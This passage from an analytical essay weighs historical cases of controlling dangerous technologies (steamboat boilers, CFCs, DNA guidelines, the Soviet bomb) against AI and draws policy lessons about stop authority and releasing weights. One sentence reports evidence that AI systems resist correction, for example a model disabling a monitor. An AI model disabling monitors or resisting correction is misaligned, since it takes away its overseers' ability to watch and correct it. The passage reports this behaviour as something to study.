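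It is better to check the four supposed differences between AI and earlier technologies separately, because the evidence for them varies in strength. The evidence that AI can be copied cheaply is very strong, and several independent groups have measured how quickly open-weight models catch up. The evidence that AI systems resist correction is newer and harder to interpret, since a model that disables a monitor may only be removing an obstacle to its task. Each difference has a partial precedent, such as encryption software or resistant bacteria. But no earlier technology had all four, so there is no example of people bringing such a technology under control.

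### What the record can support

The record supports some practical advice fairly well. Governments and companies should settle who may stop a dangerous system, and on what evidence, before they need to use that power. Kefauver's hearings and OpenAI's rule for the "Critical" level both saved time this way. Developers should be most careful about steps that put a system beyond anyone's reach, above all publishing its weights. Regulators should expect their first rules to be wrong. The steamboat law of 1838 failed and had no built-in procedure for revising it, while the CFC treaty and the later DNA guidelines both had one, and people used it.

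The record cannot be used to calculate the probability that AI will be fixed in time, because the eight cases in the table were not chosen at random and half of them are still under way. It also cannot show how long H is for AI. In the historical cases, people could estimate H from physics, chemistry or a rival's industrial capacity, though General Groves still misjudged the Soviet bomb. For AI, H depends on abilities that models do not yet have.

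Every fix in the table also came after mistakes that people survived, so the record contains no evidence about failures that allow no second try. Anyone who cites boilers or the ozone layer as grounds for confidence in a late fix for AI therefore has to show that there will be enough time for a repair and that the repair can reach every dangerous copy. The lack of evidence does not prove that a late fix would fail.
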